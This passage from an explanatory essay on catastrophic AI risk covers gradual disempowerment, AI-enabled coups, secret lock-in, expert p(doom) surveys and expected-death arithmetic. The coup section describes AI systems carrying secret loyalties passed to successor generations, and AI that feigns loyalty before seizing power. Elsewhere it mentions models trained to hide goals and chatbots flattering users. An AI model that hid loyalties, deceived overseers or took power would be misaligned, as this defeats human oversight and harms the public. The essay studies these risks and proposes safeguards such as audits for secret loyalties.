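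A government might replace many of these people with AI because rival countries were doing so, or because AI cost less and took no bribes. Crime might fall and public services improve. But a state that could predict and prevent every protest would also remove the population's last resort. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, the laws might become so complex that citizens needed AI to understand them. Politicians could still win elections and sign bills while relying on AI to tell them which bills to pass and what existing law was.

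### Culture

Ideas, customs and beliefs that help their followers have some tendency to spread, while those that ruin their followers tend to disappear along with them. This protection is weak, as the history of destructive ideologies shows, and it depends on ideas needing human followers. If AI systems could write, spread and consume culture by themselves, an idea might flourish while harming every person who came across it.

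A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

People might enjoy more art and entertainment than ever in a culture dominated by AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern technology to create and share their traditional arts but have little influence in the countries they live in. This kind of drift is especially hard to judge because culture also shapes what people want. People whose wishes had changed with their culture might say they were perfectly satisfied.

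### How pressure spreads

These three systems can keep one another in check, since governments regulate companies and public opinion constrains governments. But companies can also influence governments and public opinion. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could similarly use their profits to lobby for weaker rules and to make people more comfortable with automation, which would increase their profits further.

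Attempts to fix one system can put more strain on another. If people lose their wages, the government can tax AI-run firms and pay everyone an income, but people then depend on the government to keep paying. If AI spreads harmful ideas, the government can restrict them, but this gives it more power over what citizens believe.

All of this can happen even if no AI system is hostile and each does exactly what its owner asks, though nobody chose the overall result. A manager who refuses to automate may lose customers to a competitor who automates, and a government that refuses may fall behind a rival. Technical work that makes AI systems obedient would therefore not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

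### A state that stops depending on its workers

Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year. At first most of it comes from people's wages and spending. Thirty years later, most of it comes from AI-run firms. These figures are invented:

| | People do most of the work | AI-run firms do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from people's wages and spending | 80 | 10 |
| Tax from companies | 20 | 90 |
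| Tax lost if half the people stop working and paying | 40 | 5 |
| Extra tax from a school programme that costs 10 | 12 | 1.5 |

Citizens demand a reform that would cost the government 15 units and threaten a general strike if they don't get it. A strike costs the government half the revenue that people provide. In the first period that is 40 units, so giving in is cheaper. In the second it is 5, so the government can wait out the strike. The reform and the strike cost the same when people provide 30% of the revenue. The threat stops working even though nobody has abolished the right to strike or cancelled an election, and there may be no record of when that happened.

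The school programme used to pay for itself, but now the government would have to fund it out of generosity. If the government also pays every citizen an income, it can threaten to cut that income, while citizens have little to withhold in return. The firms have gained the bargaining power that citizens lost. A firm that provides 30 units of tax could do six times as much damage by leaving the country as half the population could by going on strike.

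Countries that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer some evidence. Their governments tend to be less responsive to citizens because they need less from them. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence shows that governments could lose one important reason to serve their citizens, not that they would stop serving them. Politicians may still believe in the constitution, and they will still fear elections as long as somebody enforces the results.

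### Seizing power with AI

In gradual disempowerment, nobody needs to want power over everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what could happen if somebody does. They also start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and officials sometimes resign or alert the press. Very advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

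- AI systems that replace soldiers or officials might be loyal to a single leader. This need not begin as a plot. During an international crisis, a government might hurriedly buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict.
- AI systems might have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a new generation that secretly served him. That generation could do the same to its successors, until secretly loyal systems controlled a country's weapons.
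- A few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into military computers.

The paper estimates how much labour the last of these could provide. It projects that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If an AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could therefore run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of it. Working around the clock, these would do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the low estimate is a quarter of that number and the high estimate, which the paper favours, is 2,500 times as large.

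Plotters might need only a small part of an army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A perfectly obedient AI would serve them best, so the danger doesn't depend on misalignment. An AI that only pretended to be loyal might help them take over and then take power from them.

Davidson and colleagues say that all this requires AI far more capable than existed in 2025. By then, researchers had trained models to hide their goals, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. They recommend that militaries buy AI from several suppliers, that nobody command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that independent experts check models for secret loyalties. They think such measures could make the risk very low, although an already powerful leader might remove some of them. The experts' 18% for power centralization also includes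 much milder harms, so it is not an estimate of this danger.

### Secret lock-in

People living under such a regime might not know whether it was permanent. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove, and only the dictatorship's inner circle knows this.

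On her account, the existential catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, whether or not people ever learn that it is permanent. Humanity could reasonably but wrongly hope, for the rest of its existence, that the dictatorship would end.

Greaves considers a definition based on objective chances that would give this answer. The definition uses the regime's chance of lasting given the technology it actually has, whatever anybody believes. That chance could be close to 100% even if everyone outside the inner circle had good reason to think it much lower. But it is hard to say which science these chances come from, since physics, psychology and political theory describe the same regime in very different ways.

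The case is a thought experiment that assumes permanence, so it isn't evidence that AI could make a regime permanent. It does show that people can't safely wait for proof of permanence before acting. Gradual disempowerment could be even harder to recognise, because there might be no inner circle that knew it was permanent. Every official and company director might assume that somebody else could still reverse it.

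### Would votes and property protect people?

Tom Davidson, who led the work on coups, criticises the gradual version in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He agrees that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity would lose its economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to the humans who own them. Competition doesn't force owners to give their property to AI, because an owner can let AI run a company unsupervised and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could keep building more of them until those wages barely covered their running costs. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

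Owning wealth or receiving a share of it through taxes may not keep people in control. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. An owner who can't follow what an AI-run company is doing may collect dividends without deciding anything. A generous tax system depends on the government responding to its citizens, which it might stop doing.

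Most people also own little capital. Davidson accepts that the economy would strongly favour a small group of owners, executives and officials, and that this could happen without any of them trying to seize power. But he doubts that this group would lose power as well. That matters for whether machines or people end up in charge, but it would matter much less to somebody who had no property and whose vote no longer counted. A permanent oligarchy could itself be an existential catastrophe, depending on how it treated everyone else.

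### Would loyal AI protect its users?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the presidents and company heads who control the leading AI systems could lose power by accident. If their AI were truthful, it would warn them. Only a few dozen people would hold such positions, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

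He also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because they are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, as airline passengers choose where to go without flying the plane. Delegating to AI becomes dangerous when people can no longer change a system's goals or remove it from its role.

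Loyal advice from AI systems may not be enough to keep people in charge when users compete. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both keep people in charge, and 8 if both automate, because their customers have lost their wages. If only one automates, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. A loyal adviser would tell each company to automate, since that pays better whatever the other does (15 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 2). If both follow this good advice, each earns 8 instead of 10. Two companies that deal with each other often could agree to keep people in charge, perhaps with help from their AI systems, but this would be much harder for thousands of companies in rival countries.

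Davidson tries to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms that adapt their models, and several competing blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify this preference. People who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. He finds this scenario more convincing than he expected, but doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for so long, because millions of AI systems could be working on the problem.

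### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both this argument and Kasirzadeh's treat people as onlookers. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it.

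Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers, known as Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička expects politics to divide between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

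He is surely right that people wouldn't be passive, which makes the smooth loss of human control described in *Gradual Disempowerment* less plausible. But he overstates a little when he says the paper leaves out opposing forces. It discusses regulation, protest and redistribution, and gives reasons why each might weaken or backfire. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, as Hollywood still needed its writers, so resistance would probably be most effective early on.

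Davidson also objects that people can deal with a slow problem as it appears. They would have longer to study it than they would in a sudden takeover, but to act on it they would need the political and economic influence they were losing. A country that kept people in charge might help others recover, unless it had fallen too far behind economically to have much influence itself.

### Past dictatorships ended

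Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, armies changed sides, economies failed or foreign enemies won. AI could remove some of these causes. Robot soldiers wouldn't change sides if they were loyal, an automated economy could survive a general strike, and AI systems could keep carrying out a dead ruler's instructions. Davidson and colleagues think coup leaders might therefore stay in power indefinitely. But they note that other countries could stop a regime that ruled only one country from becoming permanent, unless a lead in AI allowed it to dominate them too.

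The historical record is less reassuring than it looks because every regime in it depended on people. It also includes no government that had removed every cause of its own downfall. A regime that relied on AI would have new weaknesses, such as faults shared by all its systems or disputes over who had the right to give them orders.

### What researchers have measured

Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, later worked on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI affects individual users. The study used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its answers word for word. A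 few later regretted it and said the message "wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because different people were leaving ratings. Users also rated these cases more favorably than average, which fits Davidson's worry that customers might prefer AI that flatters them.

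The study measures something different from the loss of control over institutions. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may lose a skill, but the study doesn't count them as disempowered if they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. Losing skills could matter a great deal to the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, because workers whom nobody needs have less bargaining power even if they understand their situation perfectly. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection, which nobody has tested. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but express human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from those values before AI replaces anyone.

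More direct measures would include the share of national income that goes to AI systems, the number of major company decisions AI makes, and the amount it spends without supervision. Workers' share of US income has the longest record. Kulveit and his co-authors report that it has remained stable at 60%, which shows no sign of the process so far. But if their model of wages is right, the share might not fall until late in the process.

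### Why this case is hard to classify

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems and no single defining event. There may be no identifiable first victim or date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone, and that people might not detect it until they had already given up their authority.

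Under Sienicki and Sienicki's standard of permanence, two countries that look identical could belong in different categories. AI-run firms might pay 90% of the taxes in both. Voters in one country can still replace the government, and the government can still replace the AI. In the other, nobody knows how to run anything without AI, and every attempt to take back control has failed.

The best way to tell whether people still control an institution might be to test it. A tax office could work for a month without AI, or a legislature could cancel a major AI contract and see whether the government complied. Success would show that people still controlled that function at that time. If the test failed, that would be a serious warning, but it wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent, because people might relearn the skills or build new institutions.

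### The five questions

1. **How many die?** Possibly nobody. In the worst version, people can no longer afford food or energy, and humanity could die out. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance of extinction after a gradual handover of control at 50%, as a personal judgement. A coup could kill a few people or a great many.
2. **How far does the harm reach?** A coup might affect only one country. Gradual disempowerment would have to include all the major powers to be existential, since any that kept people in charge might help the rest.
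3. **How long does it last?** The change could take decades, and nobody knows whether it would be permanent.
4. **Can the survivors recover?** Yes, as long as they can still replace the systems and change the decisions.
5. **Who holds control afterwards?** After a coup, one person or a small group does. After gradual disempowerment, it could be a few owners and officials, or a network of AI-run institutions that nobody directs.

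## Comparing the severity of the cases

The cases range from an attack that killed nobody to the death of everyone, but they don't form a single scale of severity, because a collapse that kills billions can be less permanent than a change of power that kills nobody. Comparing them takes some arithmetic, probability estimates that nobody can check, and a judgement about how bad it would be for humanity to lose control of the future.

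### The cases side by side

The last column places each case on Bostrom's grid, which sorts harms by their scope and by whether the people affected can endure them. The catastrophic level that Saeri and colleagues gave their Delphi panel has no upper limit, so the first row describes a disaster that only just meets its threshold.

| Case | How many die? | How far does the harm reach? | How long does it last? | Can the survivors recover? | Who holds control afterwards? | Bostrom's grid |
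|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster at the Delphi threshold | About a million, or nobody if the harm is financial | One country or many | Probably years | Yes | People | Local or global, usually endurable |
| Hugging Face attack | Nobody | A few companies | Weeks | Yes | People | Local, endurable |
| AI takeover, if all of Carlsmith's premises hold | Anywhere from very few people to everyone | The whole world | Forever | No | AI systems | Global, terminal |
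| Extinction caused by AI | Everyone | Every inhabited place | Forever | Nobody survives | The AI, while it can keep running | Global, terminal |
| Biological attack by people using AI | Possibly millions | Possibly most countries | Months or years | Very probably | People | Global, endurable |
| MISTER collapse | Possibly billions | Almost everywhere | Years to centuries | Probably | Weak governments and armed groups | Global, endurable unless nobody can ever rebuild |
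| AI-enabled coup | A few people or a great many | One country, perhaps the world | Unknown | Only if somebody can remove the regime | One person or a small group | Global and terminal only if worldwide and permanent |
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly nobody | All the major powers | Unknown | Only while people can still replace the systems | A few owners, or institutions nobody directs | Global, terminal only if permanent |

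In nearly every case, the harm grows because people fail to notice it or step in soon enough. OpenAI missed signs for weeks, the governments in the MISTER scenario are busy with their own emergencies, and gradual disempowerment may have no identifiable starting date. Most of the damage also happens through things people built for other purposes, such as cloud accounts, power grids and tax systems.

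A worldwide case belongs in the terminal column if recovery is impossible. In two rows, recovery is impossible only by definition. Only the mildest row describes a real event.

Bostrom's grid handles disempowerment badly because it classifies a harm by what happens to each member of the group. In a comfortable world run by machines, each person might live much as they wished while humanity as a whole had lost the ability to choose anything. The grid would class this harm as endurable, though it could be terminal for humanity. The classification also depends on where people die. A million deaths spread across the world would be an endurable global harm, but a million deaths that wiped out one small country would be a terminal local harm, like genocide.

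### Probability times severity

A terrible outcome can deserve less attention than a milder one if it is much less likely. The usual way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill, which gives the expected deaths.

- A 10% chance of a million deaths: 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths.
- A 0.1% chance of extinction: 0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8.2 million expected deaths.

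Extinction is a hundred times less likely in this example, but its expected deaths are 82 times as high. Expected deaths would be equal if the probability of extinction were 100,000 / 8,200,000,000, which is about 0.0012%, or one in 82,000.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median probability of 62% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If AI progresses slowly, they gave a 1% probability by 2050 to a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A tenth of humanity is 820 million people, so a 1% chance corresponds to at least 8.2 million expected deaths. A 62% chance of an event that kills exactly 50 people corresponds to 31 expected deaths. Both figures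 are minimums, because either event could far exceed its threshold.

The million-death disaster outranks extinction unless the probability of extinction is above 0.0012%, and nobody has a forecasting record good enough to tell 0.01% from 0.0001%.

Expected deaths also show how much is at stake, whereas a government needs to know how much a particular measure would help. Halving the 10% risk would save 50,000 expected lives, and so would lowering the probability of extinction from 0.1% to about 0.0994%. A health ministry can test whether a vaccine works, but nobody could observe such a small change in the risk of extinction.

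### If future generations count

So far the calculation includes only people alive today. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with 8.2 billion people born in each century. Extinction would then prevent 82 trillion lives, 10,000 times as many as it ended, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.0012% to about 0.00000012%, or one chance in 820 million. Including future people would barely change the toll of the million-death disaster, because the population would recover.

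A totalist, who adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, would accept this larger figure if those future lives were good. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing could accept a figure close to the original 0.0012%.

### Why deaths cannot rank permanent disempowerment

Ranking catastrophes by expected deaths gives no weight to those that kill nobody. A 50% chance of a bloodless and permanent world dictatorship would rank below a fatal bus crash, because its expected number of deaths is zero. Counting future generations doesn't fix this, because they might all still be born, but into a world they couldn't change.

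Ranking disempowerment requires a measure of how good the future would be. On the scale used earlier, the future is worth 100 as things stand and 0 after extinction, so a 0.1% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 0.1 units. If disempowerment would leave the future worth 20, a 5% chance of it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 80, or 4 units. But if people would thrive under the machines and the future would still be worth 98, the same 5% chance has an expected loss of 0.1 units, equal to that of the extinction risk. The AI systems' abilities and the number of casualties are the same in both examples. Two people could agree on what will happen and still disagree about which risk is worse, because they value the resulting future differently.

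### What forecasters estimate

Forecasts of these risks depend heavily on how the question defines the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The institute used the same definition of catastrophe for its 2026 panel, so the answers below are fairly comparable.

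| Outcome caused by AI, by 2100 | Group | Median |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
| | Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| | Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |

In 2022, the experts' estimate of the risk was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The participants discussed the questions for months and had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but their views moved little. Experts know more about AI, while superforecasters have a better record of predicting events, so it isn't obvious whom to believe. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters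 expected it in 2035, but it happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, but the experts were closer, which is weak evidence that their estimate of extinction risk is also more accurate.

The 2026 panel's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in that scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow one.

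The question about catastrophe includes disasters from which humanity could recover, and neither question covers a permanent loss of control with few deaths.

### What AI researchers estimate

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question and reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

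AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same combination of outcomes. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

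A researcher who answered 10% might have meant 9% for disempowerment and 1% for extinction, or the reverse. People often omit this distinction when they repeat the figure. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The survey supports 10% only as an upper limit on the median researcher's estimate of extinction risk.

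The researchers also disagreed widely about how large the risk is, but only a minority treated it as negligible. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the lowest quarter gave 1% or less and the highest quarter 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This goes a little too far, because most of the researchers gave at least 1%, and even a 1% chance of extinction would mean 82 million expected deaths.

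It is less clear whether these researchers are representative of the rest. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in leading venues in 2023, about 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may attract people who are optimistic about AI's potential, and that changing the wording of a question can substantially change the answers.

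Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, suspects a bias in the other direction. He declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the survey's method is because of misunderstandings.

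How respondents are selected can greatly affect their answers. Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the same question, with the added condition that AI development would continue unimpeded. The median answer was between 40% and 60%. Because of that condition, and because these people had chosen to attend, their answers are weak evidence of what other people think.

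Researchers can also give extinction a worrying probability without making it their main concern. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom were not focused on existential risk. Portfolio reports that only 3% of the researchers in a survey of that size named it as their main concern. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A researcher may worry more about a harm that is already happening and still think extinction likely enough to guard against.

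*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. This was probably the survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in early October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of them favoured slowing down and 15.7% a temporary halt, or 54.9% in total.

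Cybernews asked researchers how plausible it was that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, not how probable extinction was. Of those researchers, 30.4% answered "very plausible", 33.3% "somewhat plausible" and 7.8% "not at all". A "major risk" could mean anything from a severe cyberattack to extinction, so the answers don't show how likely the researchers thought an existential catastrophe was. Almost half of them (48.5%) expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good.

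### One "p(doom)", several outcomes

AI researchers often give their estimate as a single number called p(doom). Axios notes that some people use "doom" for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment, showed how much this can matter when he published separate estimates in *My views on “doom”* (2023):

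- He gave 22% to an AI takeover.
- He gave 20% to the death of most humans within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of this, 11 points came from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war.
- He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years. This consisted of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia.

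Somebody could truthfully report Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is the probability of extinction, because the death of most humans could still leave billions alive. His numbers imply that about half of all takeovers would leave most people alive, so counting only mass deaths would miss those takeovers and all of the other permanent mistakes. He warned that the figures were imprecise and changed from day to day.

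Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, still separates the loss of control from its consequences. He tells Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happens. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

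Christiano later warned of different outcomes. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he says there is a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody or something will overthrow the government. Humanity could recover from either. The magazine calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier, and says most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

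### The public estimates of September 2026

Such numbers reached a much wider audience in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that this was his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from current models low. He worries about a future superintelligence that emerges as AI systems build ever better successors.

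The same week, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. He had told CNN in August that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

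Hinton and Hubinger both estimated the risk of literal extinction over a ten-year period. Few other public estimates are so specific. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks referred to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome, which people might survive. International Business Times nevertheless describes the estimates by Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei as "different numbers on the same claim".

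News coverage can also misstate the period a risk estimate covers. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says Hubinger's risk estimate applies to "this decade", which would leave only a few years. The article itself correctly says "the next decade".

People who speak publicly about these dangers are not a random sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledges that safety staff were overrepresented.

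Their employers' interests also make their claims harder to assess. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the messaging could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon, who had just given up his job, denied that the fears were a marketing stunt. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

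Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls the percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers, such as the use of AI in nuclear facilities, need rigorous assessment.

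Estimates of the probability of human extinction differ from an insurer's because an insurer can count past fires, while there are no past human extinctions to count. Forecasters do give useful probabilities for unique events such as elections, and one can check whether about ten of every hundred events they rated at 10% happened. Nobody can run that check on forecasts of extinction, and forecasters who are accurate about elections may not be accurate about extinction.

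The figures are therefore opinions, but they still have some value. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement, because a government that takes no precautions is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept.

### What a policymaker can do with the numbers

A policymaker can learn from the estimates that many informed people consider the risk far too high to ignore. Axios observes that 10% can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug. The conclusion doesn't require the number to be accurate, since a plane with a 1% chance of crashing would not take off either.

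Small differences between estimates are unreliable. Hinton's 10% and Musk's roughly 20% are compatible with the same evidence, and a fall from 15% to 12% in the next survey could be due entirely to a change in who replied. We also can't tell from the numbers which precautions would work. Two people who both say 10% might want opposite policies, because one fears a misaligned AI and the other fears that a single government will control the only powerful AI.

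A low forecast of catastrophe may already assume that somebody will act to prevent it, so it is not necessarily a reason to do nothing. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A government that cited their low forecasts as a reason to drop such rules would remove the grounds for those forecasts.

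Break-even calculations can help somebody who distrusts every estimate. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion. At $10 million per life, it is worth the money if it saves 1,000 expected lives, which it would do by lowering the probability of extinction by about one in 8.2 million. But almost any measure passes this test, even a useless one, because nobody could show that it failed to lower the risk by so little. A policymaker still needs some independent reason to think a measure works, such as evidence that it catches dangerous behaviour in tests.

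### Should the size of the future dominate?

If the future could contain trillions of people, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk seems to outweigh almost anything else a government could do. David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave Carlsmith's argument a very low probability, disputes this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He argues that people who believe existential risk is high should expect the future to be short, and so should value preventing any one danger less.

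Suppose that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, including this one. The chance of surviving this century is 0.8, the chance of surviving two is 0.8², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of centuries humanity will survive:

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

If people removed this century's risk, they would certainly survive the century and then face the same dangers as before, so the expected number of centuries they survive would rise from 4 to 5. Halving this century's risk would add half a century. These gains are the same whatever the constant risk is. At 1% per century, for example, removing this century's risk would raise the expected number from 99 to 100.

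This changes the earlier arithmetic. With a 20% risk in every century, extinction now would kill the 8.2 billion people alive and prevent an expected 4 × 8.2 billion future lives, a total loss of 41 billion lives rather than 82 trillion. The break-even probability becomes about 0.00024%, which is one-fifth of the figure for living people alone, rather than one ten-thousandth.

The usual reply is that we are living through an unusually dangerous period. Ord and others think humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and that the risk will fall sharply if we get through the next century or so. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one. The expected number of later centuries is then 8,000, and halving this century's risk raises it to 9,000, a gain of 1,000 centuries. If the risk instead stayed at 20% in every later century, halving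 this century's risk would add only half a century.

Thorstad answers that the later risk would have to fall extremely low and stay there, and he finds inadequate reason to expect this. Economic growth might pay for more safety, but also for more dangerous technology. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid, though perhaps not from an AI that could follow them. He seems right that anyone who relies on the vast future needs to argue for that long period of safety. But he also assumes that the risk stays constant, and nobody has evidence about dangers thousands of years from now.

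The dispute will make no difference to many readers. A 1% probability of extinction already means 82 million expected deaths among people now alive, far more than the 100,000 in the example. The dispute matters most to those who consider extinction very unlikely. Thorstad's estimate for Carlsmith's scenario was 0.00002%. Even if that scenario killed everyone, this would mean about 1,640 expected deaths among the living, so the million-death disaster would rank higher. On his model of the future, the figure rises only to 8,200, which is still below 100,000. With 82 trillion future people, it rises to about 16 million, and extinction ranks higher.

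### Does attention to extinction distract from present harm?

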